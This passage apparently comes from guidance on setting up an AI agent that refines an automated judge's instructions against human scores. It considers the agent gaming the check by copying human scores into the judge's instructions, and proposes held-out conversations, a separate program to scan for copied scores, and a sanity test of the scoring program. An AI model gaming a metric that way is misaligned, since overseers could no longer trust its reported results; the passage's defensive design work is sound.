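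She could also hide the human scores on the other hundred conversations and tell the agent only the total. The agent would then have no scores to copy into the judge's instructions, but it also couldn't see which conversations the judge had scored differently from people. In the sample log entry, that was how it worked out that hedged replies were a problem. It may be better to let the agent see those disagreements, have another program search the judge's instructions for copied scores, and rely on the held-out conversations for the final figure.

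These limits wouldn't prevent an honest mistake in the scoring program. Before the agent starts, she can give the program ten verdicts, five of them unreadable, and check that it doesn't count those five as agreements.
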